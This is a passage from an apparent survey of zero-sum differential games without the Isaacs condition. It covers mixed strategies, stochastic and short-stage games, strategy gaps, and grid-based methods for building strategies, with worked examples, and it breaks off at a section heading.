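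Sîrbu makes the same point in general terms. If one player can change actions much faster than the other can randomise, the faster player learns the result of each draw almost at once, and the game's value is again its upper or lower value in pure strategies. With a common grid, Li and Li need no Isaacs condition to obtain the same limit as Buckdahn and colleagues. But the problem arises when they pool the strategies from all grids. Their theorem then requires an Isaacs-type condition, and they show by example that it cannot be dropped.

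### Games with noise

In *Value in Mixed Strategies for Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games without Isaacs Condition* (2014), Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix extend the theorem to systems with random noise. The state follows

dX = b(s,X,u,v) ds + σ(s,X,u,v) dB,

where B is a Brownian motion. Both players may influence the strength of the noise σ as well as the drift b.

The cost is also more general. Instead of adding up costs from the start, a backward stochastic differential equation describes the cost still to come, Y(s), starting from its known form at the end:

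−dY = ℓ(s,X,Y,Z,u,v) ds − Z dB, with Y(T) = g(X(T)).

One solves for Y and Z together. Z measures how sensitive the remaining cost is to the noise, and including it lets Y(s) depend only on what has already happened. If the running cost ℓ does not involve Y or Z, the cost at the start is the usual expected total. Setting ℓ = L − rY discounts future costs at rate r.

Randomising complicates this equation because the state depends on the players' current draws, but the players learn each other's draws only at the end of the interval. Buckdahn and colleagues therefore average ℓ over the current draws and let Y jump at each grid time, when the draws become known. For the same reason, their dynamic programming principle holds only at grid times.

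The limiting equation now contains second derivatives:

∂V/∂t + min_μ max_ν E[ ½ tr(σσᵀD²V) + b·∇V + ℓ(t,x,V,∇V σ,u,v) ] = 0.

Here D²V is the matrix of second derivatives of V, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the effect of noise on a curved value function. It depends on the average of σσᵀ, which can be positive even when σ averages to zero. For example, in the game dX = uv dB, each control is −1 or 1 and the payoff is X(T)². If both players toss fair coins, uv averages to 0, but (uv)² is always 1. The solution is V(t,x) = x² + T − t, so the value is 2 when x(0) = 1 and T = 1. The coin tosses don't change the size of the noise in this game, but in x' = uv they make the drift average to 0.

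The assumptions resemble those of the deterministic theorem. The drift b, the noise σ and the terminal cost g are bounded and Lipschitz in x, and b and σ are continuous in all their arguments. The running cost ℓ is continuous and Lipschitz in x, Y and Z, is bounded when Z = 0, and satisfies a further continuity condition. The noise may be zero, so the theorem also covers deterministic games with a running cost. As with the deterministic theorem, near-optimal strategies exist on every grid, but the proof neither constructs them nor gives a rate of convergence.

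### Mixing without a grid

Sîrbu obtains the value without passing through a sequence of grids, because the players in this model sample from their distributions at every instant. A martingale problem defines the resulting law of the state's path. For a smooth function φ, let

Aφ = E[ b·∇φ + ½ tr(σσᵀD²φ) ],

where the expectation is over the two players' current distributions. A law for the path solves the martingale problem if, for every such φ, the process

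φ(X(t)) − ∫ Aφ(r) dr, with the integral running from the start to t,

has no predictable tendency to rise or fall (technically, it is a local martingale).

The existence proof turns the game into one with pure strategies by treating each distribution over actions as a single action. Sîrbu defines a new system whose drift is the average of b and whose noise coefficient is the matrix square root of the average of σσᵀ. In dX = uv dB, for instance, the average of (uv)² is 1, so the new noise coefficient is also 1. By the minimax theorem, the new game satisfies the Isaacs condition. An earlier theorem by Sîrbu on pure strategies then shows that the new game has a value, which is the unique bounded continuous viscosity solution of the mixed equation.

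A matrix square root can change abruptly even when the matrix changes smoothly, so Sîrbu assumes either that the state is one-dimensional or that σ has continuous second derivatives in x that are bounded on bounded regions. Buckdahn and colleagues do not need this assumption. In other respects Sîrbu assumes less. The drift and noise may grow in proportion to the state, as they do in linear systems, and g only has to be bounded and continuous. Sîrbu's dynamic programming principle also holds at random times that depend on the path so far, not only at grid points. The theorem does not include a running cost, however.

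For every ε > 0 there is an approximate saddle point, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Each strategy changes its distribution only finitely many times. The proof does not construct the pair. Sîrbu does not look for an exact saddle point. A class of strategies large enough to contain one would probably include pairs for which the state's path has no well-defined law.

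### Games with short stages

Another line of work starts from repeated games and shortens the stages. Sorin (2016), in *Limit value of dynamic zero-sum games with vanishing stage duration*, compares two versions of a deterministic differential game on a grid, one with relaxed controls and one with committed draws. (Player 1 again maximises in the original.) The values of both versions converge to the solution of the same HJI equation, which includes a running payoff.

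When players draw their actions at random, the game has a value on every grid, not only in the limit. A backward recursion gives this value, as it gave x² + δ(T − t) in the running example. Strategies that depend only on the time and the current state are enough. A player who could carry out the recursion exactly would also obtain an optimal mixed action for every state. However, Sorin does not prove how fast the grid values approach the limit in this general setting.

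For a simpler class of games, Sorin gives both a strategy and a bound on its loss. The system is always in one of finitely many states and jumps between them at random. The players' actions determine the jump rates q(z,z′) from state z to state z′, and the players observe the state at each grid time. If costs at time t have weight ρe^(−ρt), the limiting value W satisfies

ρW(z) = min_μ max_ν E[ ρL(z,u,v) + Σ q(z,z′)(W(z′) − W(z)) ],

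where the sum runs over all other states z′. Player 1 solves this equation once, before play begins. At each grid time, player 1 looks up the current state and draws an action from the minimising distribution μ for that state.

To bound the loss, Sorin adds the cost over one interval to the discounted value W of the state at its end. Under this strategy, the expected total exceeds W at the start of the interval by at most a constant times δ times the interval's length. Because later errors are discounted, the errors over all intervals add up to at most a constant times δ/ρ. The same argument works for player 2, so the value of the game on the grid also differs from W by an amount of order δ.

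A small example shows how fast the value converges as players hold their controls for shorter times. A machine starts out working, can break, and then stays broken, costing 1 per unit of time. It breaks at rate 2 while the players' controls match and cannot break while they differ. Let ρ = 1. In the broken state W = 1. In the working state both players toss fair coins, so the average rate of breaking is 1 and the equation becomes W = 1 − W, which gives W = 1/2. If the players have to hold their controls for a time δ, fair coins are still optimal, and solving the stage game gives a value of about 0.4876 for δ = 0.1 and 0.49875 for δ = 0.01. Reducing δ to a tenth therefore reduces the difference from 1/2 to roughly a tenth, from about 0.0124 to 0.00125.

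Sorin credits earlier versions of this convergence result to Abraham Neyman and others. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) describes another of Neyman's results, for finite games whose state both players see. As the discount rate tends to zero, meaning that the players become more patient, the value of such a game has the same limit whether the stages have length 1 or have already shrunk to nothing. This can fail when the players receive only a public signal about the state. The paper gives an example in which the limit exists for vanishing stages but not for stages of length 1, so convergence in continuous time does not guarantee that the value of the original staged game converges as the players become more patient.

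Sorin's explicit strategy also requires the players to see the state. If they observe only each other's past actions, they must use a probability distribution over the states, which varies continuously. The values still converge to the unique viscosity solution of an HJI equation, but Sorin notes that this equation has no explicit smooth solution, so the direct argument no longer works. Player 1 would need the gradient of V, rather than the list of numbers W(z) that is enough when the set of observed states is finite. Sorin lists constructing optimal strategies from the current state as a direction for further research.

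## Why does knowing the value not give a strategy?

To achieve the value of a game, player 1 has to find a distribution over actions at every state. Choosing whatever works best against a good opponent is not enough, even if player 1 knows the value exactly.

### Every action is a best reply

In the running example x' = uv, with x(0) = 1 and T = 1, if player 2 tosses a fair coin in every interval, the expected payoff is 1 + δ whatever player 1 does. Always choosing u = 1 is therefore a best reply to optimal play. But if player 2 knows that player 1 will do this, player 2 can choose v = 1 throughout, which raises the payoff from about 1 to 4.

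The same problem arises wherever a player has to randomise. All the actions that an optimal mixed strategy uses do equally well against an optimal opponent, since otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. Finding a best reply therefore doesn't determine how often to use each action. Ties also occur in games with pure strategies, but there they are usually exceptional. In *Stochastic Differential Games*, Exarchos, Theodorou and Tsiotras (2018) study players who are penalised for using fuel, and note that the optimal thrust is not unique when the benefit of a little more thrust equals the added fuel penalty. They assume that such a tie never lasts for any length of time, whereas in x' = uv it lasts for the whole game.

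Player 1 has to choose probabilities that protect against every action of player 2, which means solving the stage game. Lagoudakis and Parr (2013), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, do this with a linear program. (Their player maximises, so the inequalities here are reversed.) Write G(u,v) for the payoff of the stage game and μ(u) for the probability of action u. Player 1 minimises a number w subject to

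Σ_u μ(u) G(u,v) ≤ w for every v, with Σ_u μ(u) = 1 and every μ(u) ≥ 0.

Each action of player 2 contributes one constraint. In the last interval of the running example, if player 1 chooses u = 1 with probability p, the constraints amount to

w ≥ x² + δ² + 2|x|δ|2p − 1|.

The smallest possible w requires p = 1/2, unless x = 0.

The strategy gap measures how much a wrong choice of p can cost. For a strategy α of player 1, it is

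gap(α) = sup_β J(α,β) − V,

where J is the expected payoff, β ranges over player 2's strategies, and V is the value of the game from the same starting point. For a strategy β of player 2, the gap is V − inf_α J(α,β). Game theorists also call this quantity exploitability. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy is optimal.

Suppose player 1 uses the same p ≥ 1/2 in every interval, and let b = 2p − 1. Player 2's best reply is v = 1 throughout, and the expected payoff is (1 + b)² + (1 − b²)δ. For δ = 0.01, this gives the following results.

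| p | Payoff against a fair coin | Payoff against the best reply | Strategy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 4 | 2.99 |

A test against a fair coin does not distinguish these strategies. A test against an opponent who always plays v = −1 is even more misleading, because the worst strategy in the table brings the state to 0 and so looks like the best.

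### Where the value has no gradient

In the instantaneous game at a state, the payoff for each pair of actions depends on the gradient of V. V has no gradient at a kink, so there is no instantaneous game to solve there. The viscosity conditions still single out the right value function, but they don't specify how a player should act at the kink.

Take x' = u + 2v, where each control is −1 or 1 and the payoff is |x(T)|. Player 2 moves x away from zero and player 1 pushes it back at half the speed, so the continuous-time value is V(t,x) = |x| + T − t. To the right of zero, the gradient gives u = −1 and v = 1, and to the left both signs change. At zero, player 2 can move x either way, and player 1 wants to push in the opposite direction.

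If the last interval starts at zero, the state ends at distance 3δ if the controls agree and δ if they differ. This is matching pennies with value 2δ, whereas V gives only δ. In the stage game, the players have to randomise whenever |x| is less than δ, not only at the kink. At x = δ/2 the gradient exists and gives u = −1, but player 2 can answer with v = −1 and finish at distance 2.5δ. Optimal mixing would have kept the expected distance to 2δ.

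In *Rate of Loss Characterization that Resolves the Dilemma of the Wall Pursuit*, Milutinović, Casbeer and colleagues (2021) analyse a similar difficulty in a classic game in which the evader runs along a wall. They derive a formula for the value, but the game has a dispersal line, where the players must choose between two directions and the right choice depends on what the opponent does. If the players hold their actions for some time, they need special actions in a narrow band around the line as well as on it. This set of states is thin, but it cannot be ignored because the evader can force the pursuer onto it, as Milutinović explained to UC Santa Cruz (2023).

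The loss depends on the kind of kink in the value function. In *From open-loop representations to closed-loop feedback implementations in differential games*, Braun, Molloy and colleagues (2026) simulate a fast evader with a limited turning rate and a slower pursuer who can turn instantly. The pursuer tries to keep the evader within distance 1 for as long as possible. The game starts with the pursuer straight ahead of the evader, on a dispersal line.

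| Evader updates every | Pursuer updates every | Length of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.4435 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 3.4410 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.2275 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.3090 |

The game lasts about 6 per cent longer when the pursuer updates slowly and the evader updates quickly. Slow updates by the evader alone make almost no difference. The evader's optimal turn also jumps when the pursuer is directly behind, but correcting it late has little effect on the length of the game.

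Accurate gradients are also hard to obtain from an approximate value. Adding 0.001·sin(5000x) to x² changes it by at most 0.001, but changes its slope by up to 5, enough to reverse the slope's sign near x = 1. Braun and colleagues fitted a neural network to the value alone and computed the controls from its gradient, but found the results unsatisfactory. They did much better when they also trained the network on the gradient and the controls.

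Even an exact value at every state may not give a strategy. *Escaping two moving sensing disks* (Rubio and Ruiz, 2026) considers two pursuers who can each detect an evader within distance R. The evader is μ times as fast as they are and wants to escape both ranges as soon as possible. Let D(T) be the distance from the evader's starting point to the nearest point outside both detection disks, after the radius of each has grown by T. The value is the first time T at which D(T) < μT. A finite algorithm computes it for every starting state, but the algorithm "does not by itself produce a policy".

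The evader has a simple nearly optimal strategy, which is to run straight to a suitable point just outside the enlarged disks. The pursuers have a harder problem. When the evader is on the line through them, the exits above and below the line can be equally good, and no fixed pair of headings preserves the value against every evader move. The pursuers must respond to the evader's current heading, which they couldn't see if both sides moved simultaneously. Rubio and Ruiz give an explicit rule for pursuers who start at most 2R√(1 − 1/μ²) apart, and for some wider separations. For the remaining states, they prove only that a strategy exists, and they list finding an explicit rule for all states as an open problem.

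In this game the value can even jump as the evader's starting point changes. Suppose R = 1, μ = 2, and the pursuers start 1.1 to either side of the origin. An evader who starts on the line between them at distance 0.2 from the origin needs about 0.57 units of time to escape. An evader who starts slightly closer to the origin needs only about 0.1, because the gap between the disks is still open when the evader arrives.

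Jumps in a strategy also limit what a computer can do exactly. *Computability Aspects of Differential Games in Euclidian Spaces* (Ibragimov, Khoussainov and Pauly, 2019) uses the standard result that every computable function of real numbers is continuous. A program can read only finitely many digits of the state before it answers, so it cannot always tell which side of a jump the state is on. The paper's example is the game of lion and man, in which a lion chases an equally fast man inside a disk. Abram Besicovitch found a winning strategy for the man, but it is not computable because it requires deciding whether a point lies exactly on a line.

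### Counting the stage games

On a time grid, a player can avoid gradients by solving the stage games backwards from the final time, but the number of games can be very large. With 50 grid points in each of four dimensions, there are 50⁴ = 6.25 million states, so 100 time steps require 625 million stage games. If each player has ten actions, each stage game has 100 payoffs, and computing each payoff requires the value at a next state that usually lies between grid points. At a millisecond per stage game, a single processor would need about a week. Adding a fifth dimension with 50 grid points would increase this to about a year.

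Most of this work goes into finding the value. A player who already has the value at every grid time only needs to solve one stage game at each of those times, for the current state, which makes a hundred stage games over the whole game. But that player depends on the stored values being accurate.

Published examples are often much smaller. The numerical example in *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2020) has four dimensions with 18 grid points each, or about 105,000 states, and gives each player four headings. The paper also replaces the search for an equilibrium with a hierarchy of players who each reply to the level below. Lagoudakis and Parr describe an earlier experiment with simulated soccer on a field of four by five squares, where learning took a million steps, each requiring a linear program. Exarchos and colleagues remark that algorithms for differential games have received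 much less attention than theory, and that existing numerical methods have had limited use because grids grow with dimension.

Continuous actions also make each stage game harder to solve. A player must then find a probability distribution over a continuum, which in general can't be described by a finite list of numbers. Xu and colleagues call optimisation over such infinite-dimensional spaces inherently intractable. Some games are easier, such as x' = (u − v)², where one player needs only two actions and the other only one. Players can restrict their actions to a grid, but the stage games soon become large. If each player's control has two components with 50 levels each, each player has 2,500 actions, and every stage game has 6.25 million payoffs.

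Complexity theorists have proved that some pursuit problems are hard, but those problems differ from finding a strategy when the value is known. Ibragimov and colleagues show that no algorithm can always decide who wins a chase along a line, given a computable strategy for each player. The chase has no time limit, and the pursuer must reach the evader exactly. In the proof, the evader runs at constant speed, and the pursuer's path depends on a computer program. The pursuer catches the evader if and only if the program runs forever on at least one input, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. The theorem does not cover mixed strategies, games with a fixed final time or approximate values.

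*Escaping a Polygon* (2020) reports a result about cops chasing a robber on a graph. Finding the smallest number of cops that can catch the robber is EXPTIME-complete, so the time required grows exponentially in the worst case. The players have no need to randomise because they take turns. By contrast, a linear program solves a finite stage game in time polynomial in its size, but the number of grid states grows exponentially with the dimension.

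### How small errors in the value add up

Suppose that player 1 has approximate values V̂ that differ from the grid value V by at most ε at every state and grid time. At each grid time, player 1 solves the stage game with V̂ in place of V and draws an action from the solution μ̂. Write Ĝ for the payoffs that player 1 uses, G for the true ones, and μ* for a truly optimal distribution. Then

max_v G(μ̂,v) ≤ max_v Ĝ(μ̂,v) + ε ≤ max_v Ĝ(μ*,v) + ε ≤ max_v G(μ*,v) + 2ε.

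The outer steps hold because the two sets of payoffs differ by at most ε, and the middle step holds because μ̂ is optimal for Ĝ. The last maximum is the true value of the stage game, so player 1 falls at most 2ε short of it in a single stage.

The losses then add up by backward induction. If player 1's worst-case payoff from the next grid time onwards exceeds the value by at most c, then from the current grid time it exceeds the value by at most c + 2ε. At the final time c = 0, and there are T/δ intervals, so

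strategy gap ≤ 2εT/δ.

With ε = 0.001, T = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.2, which is 200 times the error in the value. A lemma in *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) similarly bounds a strategy's gap by the sum of its errors in the separate stages.

A shorter commitment interval can therefore worsen the guarantee. In the running example, the grid value exceeds the continuous-time value of 1 by δ, so shortening the interval reduces this excess but increases the bound on the strategy gap. For ε = 0.001, the two combine as follows.

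| δ | Grid value minus 1 | Bound on the strategy gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.089 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2 | 2.001 |

The guarantee is best near δ = 0.045. To keep the bound on the strategy gap below 0.01, player 1 needs ε ≤ 0.00005 when δ = 0.01 and ε ≤ 0.000005 when δ = 0.001.

Discounting does not remove the problem. For a single decision-maker with an exact model, *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds the loss by 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step. If γ = e^(−δ), so that costs lose weight at rate 1 per unit of time, then ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 give a bound of 0.199. For two players, Lagoudakis and Parr prove that the loss is at most twice the residual divided by 1 − γ, where the residual is the largest change that one more backward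 step would make to the approximate values.

These are worst-case bounds, but the running example shows that such losses can occur. Suppose player 1 always plays u = 1 and player 2 always plays v = 1, so the state moves steadily from 1 to 2. At each grid time, suppose we replace the values at the two possible next states, x + δ and x − δ, with their average. This changes each value by 2xδ, which is less than 4δ. All four payoffs in player 1's stage game are now equal, so every distribution solves it, including "always play u = 1". If the solver returns that solution each time, the payoff is 4. With δ = 0.0001, the modified value function is wrong by less than 0.0004 everywhere and exactly right at the starting point, yet the strategy gap is almost 3.

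The underlying reason is that a single action has little effect when the player holds it only briefly. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proves, for a single decision-maker, that the difference in value between two actions shrinks in proportion to the time step. If the approximation error is much larger than the time step, the actions are likely to be ranked in the wrong order. In the paper's experiments, standard learning methods broke down at small time steps.

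Tallec and colleagues avoid this by learning the difference between the payoff of an action and the value of the state, divided by the time step. This quantity has a limit that still depends on the action, and *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (2022) builds its learning method on that limit. In the running example with V = x², the corresponding quantity is

((x + uvδ)² − x²)/δ = 2xuv + δ,

which tends to the payoff 2xuv of the instantaneous game.

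How the error varies from state to state also matters. Adding the same number to every payoff of a stage game does not change its optimal strategies. Suppose the error V̂ − V changes by at most η per unit of distance and the state's speed is at most C. Then over an interval of length δ, the error stays within ηCδ of its value at the current state, and only this variation can mislead player 1. The same induction then bounds the gap by 2ηCT, however short the intervals are. An approximation with a small but rapidly varying error can therefore produce a worse strategy than one with a large but nearly constant error.

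### Measuring the strategy gap

Lagoudakis and Parr concede that the residual is practically impossible to compute in a large game, so bounds of this kind rarely certify an actual strategy. A more direct approach is to fix the strategy and compute the opponent's best reply. Once player 2 knows player 1's probabilities μₖ(u|x) at each grid time tₖ, player 1's draws are just noise with known odds, and player 2 faces an ordinary control problem. Starting from W_N(x) = g(x) at the final time, one works backwards with

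Wₖ(x) = max_v Σ_u μₖ(u|x) [ running cost over the interval + Wₖ₊₁(next state) ].

The strategy gap is W₀ minus the value of the game at the starting state. Each step needs only a maximum over player 2's actions instead of a linear program, because a mixture of replies cannot beat the best one. For example, if player 1 plays u = 1 with probability 0.6 in the last interval of the running example, the two possible replies give

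x² + δ² + 0.4xδ for v = 1, and x² + δ² − 0.4xδ for v = −1.

Player 2 therefore chooses v = 1 when x is positive and v = −1 when x is negative. The calculation still covers every state that play can reach, so it also requires a lot of computation in high dimensions.

We can bound the gap without knowing the game's value by also fixing a strategy for player 2 and computing player 1's best reply, which gives a payoff w₀ at the start. The value lies between w₀ and W₀, and the difference W₀ − w₀ is the sum of the two players' gaps. For example, if player 1 uses p = 0.6 throughout and player 2 tosses a fair coin, then with δ = 0.01, W₀ is about 1.45 and w₀ is about 1.01. Neither strategy can therefore be more than about 0.44 from optimal, but we can't tell from the difference alone how much each strategy contributes to it.

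If finding an exact best reply takes too much computation, one can test the strategy against a collection of opponents, but this gives only a lower bound on the gap. Rubio and Ruiz test a pursuit rule that does not use the evader's current heading. When play started from one of the states where the value jumps, the rule's largest loss against four types of evader fell from 0.00094 to 0.00026 as they shortened the time step from 0.002 to 0.0005. They present this as an observation about the cases they tested, since another evader might do better.

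This measurement is needed because the error in the value does not show how well the strategy performs. If V̂ is too high by exactly 10 at every state, including at the final time, the stage games have the same solutions as before and the strategy is still optimal. In the example with averaged values, the strategy lost almost 3 even though the value at the start was exact. Xu and colleagues therefore certify the value and the strategies separately.

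A strategy gap also depends on which replies the opponent may use. In the running example with δ = 0.01, the fair-coin strategy has a gap of zero if both players use the same grid, but it loses about 2.95 more against the opponent described earlier, who acts a hundred times as often.

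## How can a strategy be built step by step on a time grid?

If there are finitely many times, states and actions, a computer can find a mixed strategy by solving the stage games one after another. This takes a lot of computation before the game starts and very little during play. A player who already has the value function can instead steer towards nearby states where the value is favourable. If the Isaacs condition fails, the player can use a simulated copy of the system as a guide.

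### Solving the stage games backwards

Suppose the grid times t₀, …, t_N are δ apart. The direct algorithm sets V_N(x) = g(x) at the final time and works backwards. At grid time tₖ and grid state x, the stage game has the payoffs

G(u,v) = δL(x,u,v) + Vₖ₊₁(x + δf(x,u,v)).

If the next state falls between grid states, the algorithm interpolates. It then solves the linear program from the previous section with the payoffs G(u,v), choosing the probabilities μ(u) that minimise w subject to Σ_u μ(u)G(u,v) ≤ w for every v.

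The algorithm sets Vₖ(x) to the smallest w and stores the minimising μ for that time and state. During the game, player 1 observes the state at each grid time, looks up the distribution for the nearest grid state, draws an action and holds it until the next grid time. Player 2's distribution solves the corresponding program, which maximises the payoff player 2 can guarantee. Iterative methods such as regret matching, which a later section covers, can replace the linear program.

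In the running example, x' = uv with payoff x(T)², x(0) = 1, T = 1 and time step δ = 0.5. The state at time 0.5 can only be 0.5 or 1.5. The algorithm first solves the game from each of these two states, then uses the two values to solve the game at time 0. Let p be the probability that u = 1.

| Time | State | Constraint for v = 1 | Constraint for v = −1 | Best p | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
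| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4p + (1 − p) ≤ w | p + 4(1 − p) ≤ w | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | p ≤ w | 1 − p ≤ w | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p) ≤ w | 0.5p + 2.5(1 − p) ≤ w | 1/2 | 1.5 |

The last value matches the formula x(0)² + δT. In this example the same probabilities work everywhere, but usually they depend on the state. For example, if the state moves twice as fast when both players choose 1, then at time 0.5 player 1 should choose u = 1 with probability 4/11 in state 1.5 and 4/13 in state 0.5.

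The state grid also introduces an error. Suppose the grid states are h apart and h is larger than δ. In the running example, linear interpolation then acts like a random jump to a neighbouring grid state with probability δ/h. Each step adds δh to the value, so the computed value at the start is 1 + h. With h = 0.1, the computed value is 1.1 however small δ is. The true value on the time grid with δ = 0.0001 is 1.0001. A finer time grid therefore doesn't help unless the state grid becomes finer too. The error is the same at every state in this example, so the algorithm still finds the fair coin.

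Storing the strategy can also take a lot of memory. With 6.25 million states, 100 grid times and ten actions, the table contains 6.25 billion probabilities, or about 25 gigabytes at four bytes each. Storing only the values takes a tenth of the memory, but the player then has to solve a stage game at each grid time during play.

Fleming and Hernández–Hernández place this recursion in the theory of discrete-time Markov games, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the two actions. Both players may remember every earlier action. For every ε > 0, each player still has a strategy that depends only on the time and the current state and comes within ε of the game's value, even against an opponent who uses the whole history. They allow this memory because it gives a single bound, valid on every time grid, on how steeply the value can change with the state. Their convergence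 theorem for the grid values gives no rate.

### Choosing a distribution and drawing from it many times

A player can use the HJI equation to choose actions by solving the instantaneous game for the gradient of V at the current state and drawing from the resulting distribution. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández remark that this method is rarely rigorous, and they look instead for approximately optimal Markov strategies, which depend only on the time and the current state. Their strategies are approximate both because the player reads the state only at grid times and because the payoff is only within ε of the value.

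They start from the Law of Large Numbers game, in which the state moves at the average velocity f̄. With a terminal cost only, its values on a grid satisfy

Wₖ(x) = min_μ max_ν Wₖ₊₁( x + δf̄(x,μ,ν) ), with W_N(x) = g(x).

This recursion takes the value at the average next state, instead of averaging the value over the possible next states as the direct algorithm does. In the running example, the recursion gives W = x² at every grid time, without the surplus δT.

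In general, Wₖ₊₁ is curved, so the expression is no longer linear in μ and a linear program cannot solve it. The order of the minimum and maximum can also matter. Take x' = u + v with controls −1 and 1 and payoff |x(T)|, and suppose one interval remains and the state is 0. The value is δ if player 1 commits to a distribution first and 0 if player 2 does. Since the averaged game satisfies the Isaacs condition, this difference disappears as δ goes to zero.

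To turn W into a strategy, Fleming and Hernández–Hernández cut the state space into small cells. They solve the minimisation at one point in each cell and use the resulting distribution throughout the cell. If W changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, the cells have diameter r, and the dynamics do not depend on x, this costs at most 2Λr per interval. There are T/δ intervals, so to keep the total loss below εT the cells must satisfy

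r ≤ εδ/(2Λ).

In the running example, Λ = 4 because x stays between 0 and 2. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the cells can be at most 0.000125 wide, so each unit of length needs 8,000 cells. In four dimensions, the same width would require about 4 × 10¹⁵ cells per unit of volume. This is a worst-case bound, and the running example needs only one cell because the same coin is optimal everywhere.

The player then has to apply these distributions to the real system, which responds to actions. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández use the repeated draws described earlier, with one distribution for each coarse interval of length Δ and m draws from it. The expected payoff is then at most

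W₀(x(0)) + T [ ε + Λ(C₁Δ + C₂/√m) ].

C₁ and C₂ are the constants for that method's two errors, which come from the state's movement and from the sampling. The theorem assumes that f is bounded, continuous and Lipschitz in t and x, and that g is bounded and Lipschitz. It also assumes that player 2 chooses one distribution per coarse interval and draws from it on the same fine grid.

A computer can calculate W₀, so a player who knows the constants can calculate this bound. However, the proof shows only that the distance between W₀ and the true value V tends to zero. If T = 1 and player 1 can make M draws in total, then m = MΔ, and the best choice of Δ is proportional to M^(−1/3). With this choice, the part of the bound that depends on Δ and m also shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many draws.

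The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. In the running example with Δ = 0.1 and m = 100, the bound is 0.4 but the expected loss is 0.001, because the value x² is smooth and the effects of random movements up and down almost cancel. They cancel less well at a kink. If the payoff is |x(T)| and the state starts at 0, every movement away from zero hurts player 1, and the expected loss is about 0.025, compared with a bound of 0.1.

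### Steering towards a favourable state

Nikolai Krasovskii and Andrei Subbotin developed a method called extremal aiming, which uses the value function without its gradient. Maldonado López and Oliu-Barton base their proof that the value exists on this method. They assume the Isaacs condition, so the strategies are pure. (Their player 2 minimises, so the players' roles are exchanged here.)

Let ℓ be the value at the start, and call a state favourable at time t if V(t,x) ≤ ℓ. If the state is favourable at the end, player 1 pays at most ℓ. At each grid time, player 1 finds the favourable state w closest to the current state x and chooses an action u that attains

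min_u max_v (x − w)·f(t,x,u,v).

Player 1 holds this action until the next grid time. The action pushes the state towards w as strongly as player 2 allows. If x is already favourable, then x = w and player 1 can choose any action.

The proof compares the real motion with an imaginary one that starts at w. In the imaginary motion, player 2 holds an action v* that is optimal in the same one-shot game, and player 1 replies in a way that keeps the state favourable. By the Isaacs condition, player 1's real action and v* form a saddle point, so to first order the two motions do not move apart. If D is the distance from the real state to the nearest favourable state, then over an interval of length δ

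new D² ≤ (1 + Aδ)D² + Bδ²

for some constants A and B. D starts at zero. In a game of length 1, there are 1/δ intervals, so the terms Bδ² add up to B/δ·δ² = Bδ, and at the end D² ≤ e^A Bδ. The payoff therefore exceeds the value by at most a constant times √δ. Reducing this bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many intervals.

The method also works where the value function has a kink. In the earlier example x' = u + 2v with payoff |x(T)|, the value is |x| + T − t, which has no gradient at x = 0. If the game starts at x = 0 and T = 1, the favourable states at time t are those between −t and t. Player 1 can choose any action inside this range and pushes back towards zero outside it.

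In the worst case for one interval, the state starts at the edge of the range and both players push it outwards. The state then moves by 3δ while the edge moves by δ, so the state ends up 2δ outside. From then on, player 1 pushes back at speed 1 while player 2 pushes outwards at speed 2, so the state moves outwards no faster than the edge and the gap does not grow. The final payoff is therefore at most 1 + 2δ, and the loss in this example is proportional to δ instead of √δ.

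### Smoothing the value

Another way to choose a direction is to smooth the value function first. In *A Zero-Sum Differential Game with Exit Time*, Kolpakova (2024) does this for games that end when the state reaches a boundary. Player 1 wants to reach a target at low cost and must avoid a second set, the lifeline, where the cost is infinite. The value can therefore be infinite and can jump. In one example, the state always moves away from the target at 0 and into the lifeline at 1, so the value is 0 at the target and infinite at every other point.

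Kolpakova first replaces the value φ by 1 − e^(−φ), which lies between 0 and 1 even if φ is infinite. Write z for this transformed value. Its smoothed version is

z_α(x) = min_y [ z(y) + w_α(x,y) ],

where w_α is a smooth penalty that grows with the distance between x and y. The penalty becomes steeper as α gets smaller, and the best y lies within 2α of x. Player 1 uses the gradient of the penalty with respect to x as the direction s, and chooses the action that minimises max_v s·f(x,u,v). This steers the state towards y, a nearby point where the value is lower. The direction s always exists because the penalty is smooth, even if z has a kink or a jump.

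For example, smoothing |x| with the simpler penalty (x − y)²/(2α) gives x²/(2α) when |x| ≤ α, and |x| − α/2 otherwise. A parabola replaces the kink at zero, and the slope changes gradually from −1 to 1. Smoothing −|x| leaves the kink, because from zero the points α and −α are equally good. Player 1 can choose either one and steer towards it.

Kolpakova proves that player 1 can guarantee any cost above the value if α and the time step are small enough. Because the player acts in steps, a state within a small distance of the target counts as having reached it. The theorem assumes the Isaacs condition and gives no rate of convergence.

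Adding noise also smooths a value function. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández recall that Fleming's 1964 work added second derivatives, multiplied by a small constant a, to the HJI equation for the mixed value. The new equation has a smooth solution that tends to the value as a goes to zero. In the running example, this solution is x² + 2a(T − t). Interpolating on a grid with spacing h has the same effect as choosing a = h/2, which explains the error of h in the direct algorithm.

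### Following a simulated guide

Extremal aiming does not work for the dynamics x' = uv, where the Isaacs condition fails. Player 1 has to randomise, which makes the state's path unpredictable.

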